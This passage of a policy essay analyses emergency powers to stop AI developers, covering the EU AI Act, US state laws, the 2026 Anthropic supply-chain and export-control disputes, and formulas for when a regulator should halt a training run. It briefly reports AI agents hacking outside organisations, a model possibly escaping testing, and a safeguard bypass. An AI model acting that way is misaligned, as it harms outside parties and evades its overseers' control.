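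Some applicants do win suspensions. CMS's *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery* describes a club that won a suspension of an order to pay back state aid. *Availability of interim measures before the General Court* finds that the courts have recently interpreted the conditions more flexibly. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site, and the Court of Justice restored the duty six months later. Suspending a database rule for six months does little damage, but a suspension of that length would give a developer time to release a model that the Commission had tried to keep off the market.

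Companies can't run out the deadline for a fine by litigating. The Commission normally has five years to impose one. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and it pauses while a case is before the EU courts.

The Commission has not yet tested any of this. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a separate group of requests concerned safety and security.

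In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since. Several campaign groups and researchers wanted the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. There was no sign of an interim measure by then. The Commission may have been cautious, or it may have thought the danger had passed.

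The Commission may also doubt that it has the power to act. Euronews asked whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing, which may never have been on the market. The same doubt applies to the dangerous training run in the opening example. The emergency power depends on an infringement of the Act, and the only measure it names is keeping a model off the market. A developer could argue that a half-trained model on its own servers isn't on the market and that the Commission can't order the chips switched off.

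### American state laws punish afterwards

California's and New York's frontier AI laws rely on reports and fines. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model, even after a developer reports an emergency.

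New York's RAISE Act is similar. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law authorizes emergency orders like those the NRC and the FAA can issue. An attorney general who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade a judge, probably by relying on other laws as well.

California nearly adopted a stronger system in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and would have let the attorney general seek a court order against a developer that threatened public safety. A federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Requiring a court order means that an independent judge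 decides from the start, but a judge with only an afternoon to study a model evaluation may trust the government too much or refuse to act.

### How each design fails

If the trigger for an emergency order is too broad, officials can use it against a target they merely dislike, but if it is too narrow, they may be unable to stop a real danger. The EU requires an infringement, and a model might be dangerous without breaking any rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on safety grounds alone, which would suit AI better because rules written this year may not cover what next year's models can do. To limit abuse, the trigger could require specific findings, such as a failed biological test that a second laboratory has confirmed.

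A regulator can stop a danger quickly if its own staff have the power to do so, but they may not use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia the following March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. No hearing or appeal had prevented the agency from acting sooner. An AI enforcement body could require officials to record their reasons when they decline to stop a model after a failed test, so that someone else can question the decision in time to change it.

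If a shutdown order lapses unless the regulator holds a hearing in time, as orders closing surface mines did, a dangerous run could restart because a panel member fell ill or the developer sent its evidence late. If the order never lapses, the regulator can keep an innocent developer shut down by postponing the hearing, and has little reason to hurry. A rule could extend the order for any delay the developer causes and end it for any delay the regulator causes, with a short grace period for emergencies. The two sides would then argue about who caused the delay, but a panel could settle that faster than it could decide whether the model was dangerous.

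Compensation would make wrongful stops less harmful to innocent developers. The Chicago storage company could have sued the inspectors for the price of its 47 barrels of poultry. Few modern agencies pay for mistaken emergency orders, and a stopped training run can cost far more than the poultry did. If the money came from the enforcement body's budget, officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. A separate fund, paid for by a levy on all large developers, would reduce that pressure, though developers would then have less reason to limit their losses during a stop.

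## What happened when the United States acted against Anthropic before hearing it?

In 2026 the United States government twice acted against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, without hearing it first. In February and March it cut the company off from federal work after a contract dispute. In June it used export controls because of a reported weakness in two models' safeguards. Only the June action concerned a dangerous capability, but the contract dispute led to two lawsuits, which provide much more evidence about what a hearing could have changed.

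### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export-control letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a reported way to bypass the safeguards that make the models refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic shut the models down for all users. The government partly eased its restrictions on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic also made commitments.

Export controls let the government act quickly. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence to send a product or technology abroad, without inviting comments first. In August 2022 such a letter stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, with immediate effect. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually rely on to challenge an agency in court. A company can still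 bring a constitutional claim, but if it wants its product back within weeks, it will probably negotiate. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic's obedience is little evidence of how companies would act if compliance were voluntary.

Americans lost access to the models too, even though the rule was about exports. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so a developer that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have to cut everyone off. Even a short hearing would give a developer the chance to point that out.

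There is a good case for acting at once on a report like this, because any user can try a bypass once word of it spreads, and the danger continues while the two sides argue. But surprise matters little with a hosted model, so the government had to weigh only the delay from a hearing. An afternoon with the company's engineers might be enough to reproduce a bypass and find out whether a quick repair would do instead of a shutdown.

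An 18-day shutdown would cost $60 million at $100 million a month, the figure from the earlier invented example. By Kaplow's rule, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion disaster was above about 6%. Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the chance was that high, and nobody has shown that the shutdown averted a catastrophe. The government may have overestimated the danger and then changed its mind, or Anthropic may have removed the danger in those 18 days.

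Much of the rule-of-law objection to such letters rests on this uncertainty. When a case ends in a private bargain, no independent person decides whether the evidence justified the shutdown, or whether the company's promises had anything to do with the danger. A company losing money every day might agree to almost anything, and officials who noticed this could use the same power to win concessions they had no authority to demand.

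### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts of the earlier episode. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

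That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic wanted limits on its own model, and the government wanted them removed. The department was not trying to prevent a catastrophe, and an AI enforcement body would expect to have roughly the opposite dispute with a developer.

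On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

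The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was ordering the designation, that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and that "this decision is final."

The department wrote its analysis afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

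Anthropic therefore had three days' warning of a punishment but no notice of the accusation. It knew the department disliked its terms, but not that the department would claim Anthropic could sabotage Claude in the middle of a military operation, so it could not explain why it thought this was impossible. Anthropic had already been in court for ten days when, according to its brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), it received one of the two written determinations on 19 March.

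### Two statutes and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because each statute required it to sue in a different court. Judge Rita Lin heard one in California, and the other went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that handles many challenges to government agencies. There, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

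| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was there a reason to skip a prior hearing? | No, the government showed no urgency | Yes, the government had a legitimate need to act quickly |
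| Was a later hearing enough? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The FASCSA designation stands |

The two laws also have different safeguards. FASCSA normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides, but an agency can postpone this if it finds an urgent national security interest. Hegseth made that finding. Section 3252 provides no hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed this was because Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind. Instead of a hearing, the law requires the defence secretary to conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives.

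The courts disagreed most directly about urgency. Lin applied the *Mathews* test and found no reason to skip a prior hearing, because the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and controlled when any new version of Claude would go into use. The majority in Washington pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

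Lin's answer is more convincing on this point. The department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, so a week for written comments would have lengthened its exposure by about 4%, or less if officials could have begun planning the removal while Anthropic wrote its reply. Software failures do more harm in a war, though, and the majority could fairly answer that judges are badly placed to tell a defence secretary at the start of one how long he can wait.

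Another panel of the D.C. Circuit decided a third case, *Hesai*, on 18 August, between the two lawsuits' main hearings and their final rulings. It ruled for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the department had listed as a Chinese military company. The listing had damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically barred it from certain government contracts, which was enough to entitle it to due process. Before listing a company this way, the government must notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency.

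Lin relied on *Hesai* nine days later and saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. In September, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result. It could not overrule *Hesai*, which an earlier panel of the same court had decided, but the two decisions are compatible if the war supplied the urgency missing in *Hesai*. They give officials a strong incentive to call a case urgent.

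Henderson's dissent concerned what FASCSA covers. She thought Congress had wanted to stop hostile acts such as sabotage, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product was doing nothing of the kind. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a national-security designation, as the technology news site MeriTalk reported. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the opposite of her view.)

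The majority's reading is broad, which matters for any emergency power. The National Law Review points out that it could cover an ordinary software company that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. If almost every supplier meets the condition for using a power, that condition no longer protects anyone, and a target can contest little at a hearing except whether officials acted for a bad reason.

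On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California case. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

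### Would a hearing have changed the decision?

Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model cannot change by itself and that the company has no access to it. To alter Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department would test before using. Anthropic also can't see what military users ask. Lin called the department's view a "core misunderstanding" of the technology and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected it beforehand.

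She was probably right. The two sides exchanged emails for three months, and one question about remote access would have exposed the mistake. The government's lawyers had largely abandoned the claim by the time Lin ruled. This is good evidence that a target can correct a technical error that officials have missed despite months of contact with the target.

A hearing might not have saved the contract. After the government gave up its claim about remote access, it still argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model and that the company could no longer be trusted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the D.C. Circuit's majority rejected Anthropic's complaint about the missing hearing partly because the company could respond later, and its answers had not changed the secretary's findings. The remaining concerns may have been enough to justify the decision. But the department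 was reviewing a decision that its own head had publicly called final, so its refusal to change course is weak evidence that the decision was right. An outside reviewer would have made the later hearing a fairer test.

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had technical means to enforce its limits on military users. Lin found that it did not, and that the limits existed only in the contract. The majority in Washington held that Anthropic could train restrictions into the model, and that such restrictions had already blocked tasks for government users. In California, the government stressed an example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, so the example is poor evidence about a military model, although it does show that training can make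 a model refuse a government user's request.

Both courts could be partly right, because a company that can't reach a model after delivery can still shape it beforehand. The dispute then depends on whether the department's tests would catch a hidden restriction. A panel with technical members could have examined the tests and ordered new ones. The appeals judges had to rely on the written record, and at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, so if opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the department would have had to exclude Anthropic's rivals as well.

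Some of the government's supporters think the technical details are beside the point. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His argument is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It doesn't explain why the department had to act before hearing Anthropic, or why it needed to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

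The government didn't need secrecy either, since it put its whole record in the California case on the public docket. Withholding the memo at first protected no intelligence source and only kept the accusation from the people best able to show that part of it was wrong.

### What speed and delay cost each side

On 26 March, 27 days after the social media posts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures challenged there. Judge Lin delayed the order's effect by a week so the government could ask a higher court to suspend it. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension.

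The other designation stayed in force. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend it during the case. The same three judges who later decided the case refused on 8 April in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war. They agreed to speed up the case, and lawyers argued it in May, but the judges then asked twice for more written arguments and did not rule until 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic sued.

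The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have fallen around 1 September. If Anthropic had won in Washington, the win would have come after that deadline. A hearing that late can clear a company's name and let it compete again, but it can't do much about the original loss. By comparison, pilots in FAA cases get a full decision within 60 days.

Anthropic estimated that the measures in the California case could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in place. It also said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the government's actions. Anthropic gave these figures while asking a court for help. The majority in Washington doubted the claimed harm to Anthropic's reputation and noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. But Lin's order was in force for most of that period, so the company's growth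 is weak evidence of what the full set of bans would have done.

The lawsuits didn't slow the government down much. Under both rulings it could still choose other suppliers, and the designation that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was never suspended. Opponents of strong due process worry that a target could keep a dangerous activity going by suing, but that didn't happen in the D.C. case. The California court did suspend the measures while the government still claimed that Anthropic could sabotage Claude, but the order didn't require the department to keep using Claude.

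### Who obeyed, and why

Government agencies obeyed the president's post within hours. The General Services Administration and the federal personnel office cut off Claude the same day, and by the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to use it. Contractors started looking for replacements. At least one partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

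Some of those who complied were following an order that Hegseth had no power to give. The government later conceded that no statute let him forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but by then law firms had warned their clients to reconsider their ties to the company. An AI enforcement body's order could likewise lead cloud providers and customers to abandon a developer to protect themselves. A court that later cancelled the order could not make the customers return.

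Anthropic kept cooperating with the government while suing it. It briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. This counts against the theory that unfair treatment destroys willingness to cooperate. However, Anthropic wanted government customers and a judge's order protected it for most of that time, and one company's behaviour can't show what others would do.

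The effect on other developers might be worse. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working at major AI companies predicted that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks of AI. Nobody has measured that effect, but an enforcement body would need developers to volunteer bad news about their models. Amodei had done something close to that when he told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, other developers have a reason to keep such doubts to themselves. But if the majority in Washington is right, developers have learned only that a supplier can lose a customer by refusing the customer's terms.

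Anthropic was also unusually well placed to fight the ban. It could afford two lawsuits at once, and its supporters in Washington included 149 former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. A smaller developer facing the same ban might have lost most of its customers in the 27 days before any court intervened.

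## How much process can a body guarding against catastrophe afford?

An enforcement body risks missing a violation if it waits for a hearing, and wrongly stopping someone if it doesn't. If it knew how likely and how harmful each mistake was, it could work out which one to risk.

### A rule for stopping first

Let p be the probability that the target is dangerous, h the chance per month that a dangerous target causes a catastrophe, L the loss from a catastrophe, and c what a wrongful stop costs per month. Suppose that a hearing takes T months and reaches the right answer. If the body waits for the hearing, the expected loss is p × h × L × T. If it stops the target first, the expected loss is (1 − p) × c × T. Both sides contain T, so it cancels, and the body should stop first when

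p × h × L > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (hL + c)

Suppose a dangerous target has a one in 1,000 chance each month of causing a catastrophe, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a wrongful stop costs $2 billion a month. The expected loss from a dangerous target is then $10 billion a month, and the threshold is 2 / (10 + 2), or one in six. In the earlier example of 1,000 computing sites, each site flagged by monitoring had a 23% chance of being in breach. If every breach were dangerous, the flagged sites would be above the threshold, and the body should stop them before hearing their operators.

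The length of the hearing doesn't affect which mistake is worse, but it multiplies the cost of both.

| Chance that the target is dangerous | Length of hearing | Expected loss if the body waits | Expected loss if it stops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Three months | $3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 10% | Half a month | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 30% | Three months | $9 billion | $4.2 billion |
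| 30% | Half a month | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |

A faster hearing saves $2.5 billion at 10%, where the body should wait for the hearing before ordering a stop, and $3.5 billion at 30%, where it should order the stop first. Those savings would pay for many judges and engineers, so people who disagree about when to hold the hearing should still agree that it should be quick.

The cancellation depends on the danger building up steadily, but some dangers come all at once. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, nearly all the harm comes from the moment of publication, and a body that waits even a day may prevent almost none of it. Kaplow's rule suits those cases better, and in them a quicker hearing afterward does lower the threshold.

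### When the stakes have no ceiling

The rule gives sensible answers for large losses but strange ones for enormous losses. The table holds h and c fixed and varies L.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Expected monthly loss from a dangerous target | Threshold for stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | 95% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 67% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 17% |
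| $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $80,000 trillion | $80 trillion | 0.0025% |

The last row shows the cost of human extinction at $10 million for each of eight billion lives. At that cost, the body should stop a developer on a suspicion with a one in 40,000 chance of being right. Nobody can be that sure that a frontier model is safe, so the body could stop any developer at any time. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

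The rule is also easy to manipulate. Evidence about a particular developer mostly changes p, while h and L are guesses about a catastrophe that has never happened. In the original example, the threshold drops from 17% to 2% if h is one in 100 and rises to 67% if h is one in 10,000. An official who wanted to close a laboratory could probably find a respectable expert whose estimate was high enough.

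One way to limit this is to set a minimum for p that applies however large L is. American courts already do something similar when a party asks for an injunction before trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar, the Supreme Court held that a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm was too lenient a test. The minimum doesn't have to be high. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the American order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX rested on the preliminary evidence available within days of the second crash, before anyone had found the cause.

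A minimum also means tolerating some risk, however. If the body may not act below 5% and has a 4% suspicion of a developer, it has to let the run continue and accept a one in 25,000 chance of catastrophe each month. People who take the last row of the table literally would find that unacceptable. The better defence of a minimum is that nobody can tell a 0.0025% suspicion from a 0.001% one, or from none at all, so a body that claimed to act on such numbers would actually be acting for some other reason.

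Limiting how long an order lasts reduces the damage when the suspicion is wrong. Under the American Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order by itself if a lawsuit isn't practicable, but the order lasts for at most 60 days. At $2 billion a month, a mistake of that length would cost $4 billion. But officials can often avoid a time limit by issuing the order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked it because the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the first moratorium.

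The drilling case also shows that some costs continue after a stop ends. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf, permits for deepwater drilling fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

To make a time limit effective, the body could require stronger evidence for each renewal. It might accept a 5% suspicion for the first week, one in six for the next two months, and more than 50% after that. The standard rises because the body has had more time to learn. If its experts have had a model for two months and still can't raise their suspicion above 5%, the first alarm was probably wrong. The formula alone doesn't justify a rising standard, because a steady danger is as bad in the third month as in the first.

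### What if a stop makes a catastrophe more likely?

Stopping the wrong developer could itself bring a catastrophe closer. A less careful rival might take the lead. Officials who learned that they could close a laboratory on a hunch might use the same power to take control of the technology for themselves. Let s be the chance of catastrophe that a wrongful stop adds each month. The body should then stop first when

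p × h × L > (1 − p) × (c + s × L)

With the original numbers and an s of one in 10,000, a tenth of h, the threshold rises from 17% to 23%. More importantly, it no longer falls towards zero as L grows. L now appears on both sides of the comparison, so when L is very large, c hardly matters and the threshold approaches s / (h + s), which is one in eleven. The conclusion that any suspicion justifies a stop depends on counting catastrophes on only one side.

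Supporters of a general halt to frontier AI would reject this correction because they would say that almost no stop at the frontier is wrongful. If nearly every frontier run is dangerous, stopping any of them slows the race, and s is zero or even negative. Much of the disagreement about hearings is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous frontier runs are. People who think most runs are safe have to worry about which developer the body stops, unlike people who think none are.

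### Firms that stop reporting

A wrongful stop can also leave the body with less information. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents days later. In cases like this, an enforcement body depends on the developer to recognise the problem and admit it. Perez found that in almost every set of AI rules, the authorities would act on knowledge that comes from the regulated firm. A developer that has watched a competitor lose months of work over a misread test may volunteer less about its own tests.

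Let r be the added chance of a catastrophe somewhere else because a wrongful stop has made other developers less open. Unlike the earlier costs, this one doesn't depend on how long the stop lasts, since the news does the damage. The body should stop first when

p × h × L × T > (1 − p) × (c × T + r × L)

If a target is 30% likely to be dangerous and a hearing lasts a month, with the original values for the rest, waiting has an expected cost of $3 billion. Without the new term, stopping first has an expected cost of $1.4 billion, so the body should stop first. Setting r to one in 2,000 adds $5 billion to the cost of a wrongful stop. This raises the expected cost of stopping first to $4.9 billion, so the body should wait. For this target, waiting is better whenever r is above about one in 4,400.

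Because T no longer cancels, the threshold depends on how quickly the body can hold the hearing.

| Length of the prior hearing | Threshold for stopping first |
|---|---|
| One day | 94% |
| One week | 70% |
| One month | 41% |
| Six months | 22% |

If the body can hear the developer within a day, it should almost always do so before it acts, because a day's extra danger is small compared with the damage a mistake does to reporting. If the hearing takes six months, the threshold is not far above the original one in six, and the body should usually stop a target it seriously suspects without waiting. For a one-month hearing, the threshold never falls below one in three, however large L is.

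These figures depend on a value of r that nobody has measured. The experiments on compliance suggest that firms cooperate somewhat more when an authority listens to them, and Anthropic kept briefing the government while suing it, so r may be much smaller than one in 2,000. A one-day hearing will miss some mistakes that a longer one would catch, and each missed mistake still discourages reporting. The calculation also fails if the developer could use that day to copy or publish the weights.

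The body has other ways to protect reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would make leading AI companies report incidents, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A legal duty can't cover every odd test result. For those it misses, the body might promise not to fine a developer over anything the developer reported first, while keeping the power to stop the model. Without that promise, even a correct decision to stop a model would discourage other developers from reporting.

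### The argument for deferring to the executive

The best-known case for leaving emergency decisions to the executive is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about terrorism by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, excerpted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007). They argue that a government that works well has already found every measure that improves security without reducing liberty, so any further gain in security must reduce liberty. An emergency changes how much security and liberty are each worth, and the government adjusts the balance between them. Judges have less information and expertise, so there is no reason to expect them to choose better. Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges should uphold an emergency measure if there is "any rational basis" for it, which in practice means almost always.

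Posner and Vermeule answer several objections. They argue that frightened officials may overreact, but fear can also overcome inertia, and judges get frightened too. A majority may put the burden of its security on a minority, they say, but it might just as easily demand too much liberty. Some critics predict a ratchet, in which governments take powers in a crisis and never give them back. Posner and Vermeule reply that these critics rarely identify a mechanism that would make the powers permanent, and that American history provides no evidence of one.

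Huq (2007), in *Foolish Deference*, attacked the premise that the government works well. He thought it conflicted with the growing evidence of negligence and misconduct by the Bush administration, which was then claiming such powers for itself. Posner and Vermeule's conclusion depends on whether an AI enforcement body would do better, which is an open question.

Posner and Vermeule's argument also fits AI less well than terrorism. They compare the government with a judge, and the government usually does know more about a terrorist plot. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer often knows more than either, as the Defense Department's mistake about remote access to Claude showed, and telling judges to defer doesn't give the government that knowledge. Their reasons for a court not to second-guess the body also don't count against the body listening to the developer before it decides.

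A test of "any rational basis" would also be very weak when the stakes are unlimited. If a one-in-40,000 suspicion can justify a stop in theory, officials will always have a rational basis, and the court will have nothing left to review.

Some writers on AI also want one person to be able to act alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single project to build AI that could match people at most intellectual work, recommends giving the President unilateral power to halt the project's training runs immediately. The case for sole discretion is stronger there than for a regulator of private firms, because a president who halted a run by mistake would mostly delay his own project and would have no competitor to favour.

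### Why emergency staff follow protocols

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009), a reply to defenders of executive discretion, opens with a scene in a hospital. Holmes's daughter was in a coma after a fall, and two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read the blood type from the bag, and the other read the name and blood type from the chart. They then swapped the bag and the chart and did it again. They took several seconds to do this even though every second mattered, because people in a hurry make mistakes and giving a patient the wrong blood can be fatal.

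Defenders of discretion answer that nurses see the same problems every day, while a nuclear terrorist, or a new kind of AI model, is unprecedented. Holmes thought this confuses novelty with urgency. People most need a practised drill when a threat is urgent, because they have no time to think. A novel threat may leave plenty of time. He expected the danger of nuclear terrorism to last for decades, so the government had time to consult people and revise its plans. Even if nobody can write down in advance what to do about a novel threat, a government can still write down how to decide, as hospitals do when they require a second opinion before major surgery.

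Both kinds of rule would be useful in AI. A large training run may produce an unfamiliar capability, but it usually takes weeks, which leaves time for a second laboratory to repeat the test. A way to bypass a public model's safeguards is more urgent once word of it spreads, but such bypasses are common enough for the body to rehearse its response. In a routine close to the nurses', one official could read out the model version and test score while another checks both against the original files, and then they would swap roles. This would take minutes and catch mistakes such as testing the wrong version.

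The nurses' routine is a weaker precedent for a hearing, because they checked the blood against the chart without giving the patient's family a chance to object. Protocols like this are evidence that an authority in a hurry should check its own work, but not that it should argue with the target, which has an interest in the answer and may be lying. The case for asking the developer has to rest on what the developer knows and on the value of its future reports. Holmes touches on the second point in a footnote about the police, arguing that heavy-handed tactics can make a community less willing to share urgent information.

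In a sharper complaint about unchecked power, which NYU Law quotes, he wrote that the Bush administration had gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward".

### Does procedure favour the firms?

Holmes acknowledges that not every protocol helps. A five-step checklist in Michigan's intensive care units, with instructions as simple as washing hands, cut bloodstream infections by two-thirds within three months. The office that protects research subjects then banned the checklist because its use had skipped another procedure, obtaining consent, and so violated the rights of patients and staff.

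In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argues that this happens throughout American government. He defines proceduralism as the formal legal obstacles an agency must clear before it can act. These obstacles are never neutral, because stricter review by the courts tends to help whoever has the most to lose from government action. One of his examples is the Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill that would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important new rules. Its opponents expected it to delay or prevent those rules. Lawyers defend procedure as a source of legitimacy and a protection against capture (control of an agency by the interests it regulates). Bagley thinks procedure serves both purposes less directly than they suppose, and sometimes undermines them.

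He still wants some checks on officials. Congress and the president can restrain an agency that has few legal procedures, and agencies adopt many internal rules voluntarily. The argument has become influential among liberals who want the government to get more done, including the journalist Ezra Klein, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center.

One criticism is that Bagley doesn't say where the binding rules should come from. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, answers that courts should look to the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general procedures for American agencies. For AI, this would mean that a legislature chooses the protections when it creates the enforcement body, so that judges don't add new ones case by case. If the statute didn't address hearings, courts would have to decide whether to require them.

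Procedure favours developers only when they can keep working while it lasts. Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for permission, so every extra step costs it money and the body has no reason to hurry. The same is true when an interim order stays in force during an appeal.

American courts usually treat a licence that someone already holds as property, which the government can't take away without due process, but a person who only hopes for a licence has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If each licence covered one training run and then expired, the regulator could refuse the next one with less procedure than it would need to revoke a permanent licence. Some researchers would build expiry into the hardware, with chips that stop working unless an authority periodically renews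 their permission. Perez notes that this reverses the usual default. It would also let an authority shut a developer down by doing nothing, and the developer might struggle to appeal because there would be no formal decision to challenge.

The best time to argue may be before a training run begins. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests planned pauses, including one before training starts and another before anyone uses the model for internal research. Before training starts, there is no model to cause harm, so h is zero and the only downside of a hearing is the delay. The developer and the body could use that pause to agree on the tests and scores that would stop the run. Any later dispute would only be about whether the model had reached one of those scores, which an expert panel could settle in days.

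### An interim order

Before an interim order takes effect, the rule supports only protections that take hours or days. The body should confirm the result at a second laboratory if that is quick, write down the danger it suspects, and name the condition that would let the developer resume. It should also speak to the developer's engineers, unless a warning would let the developer hide the model or destroy records.

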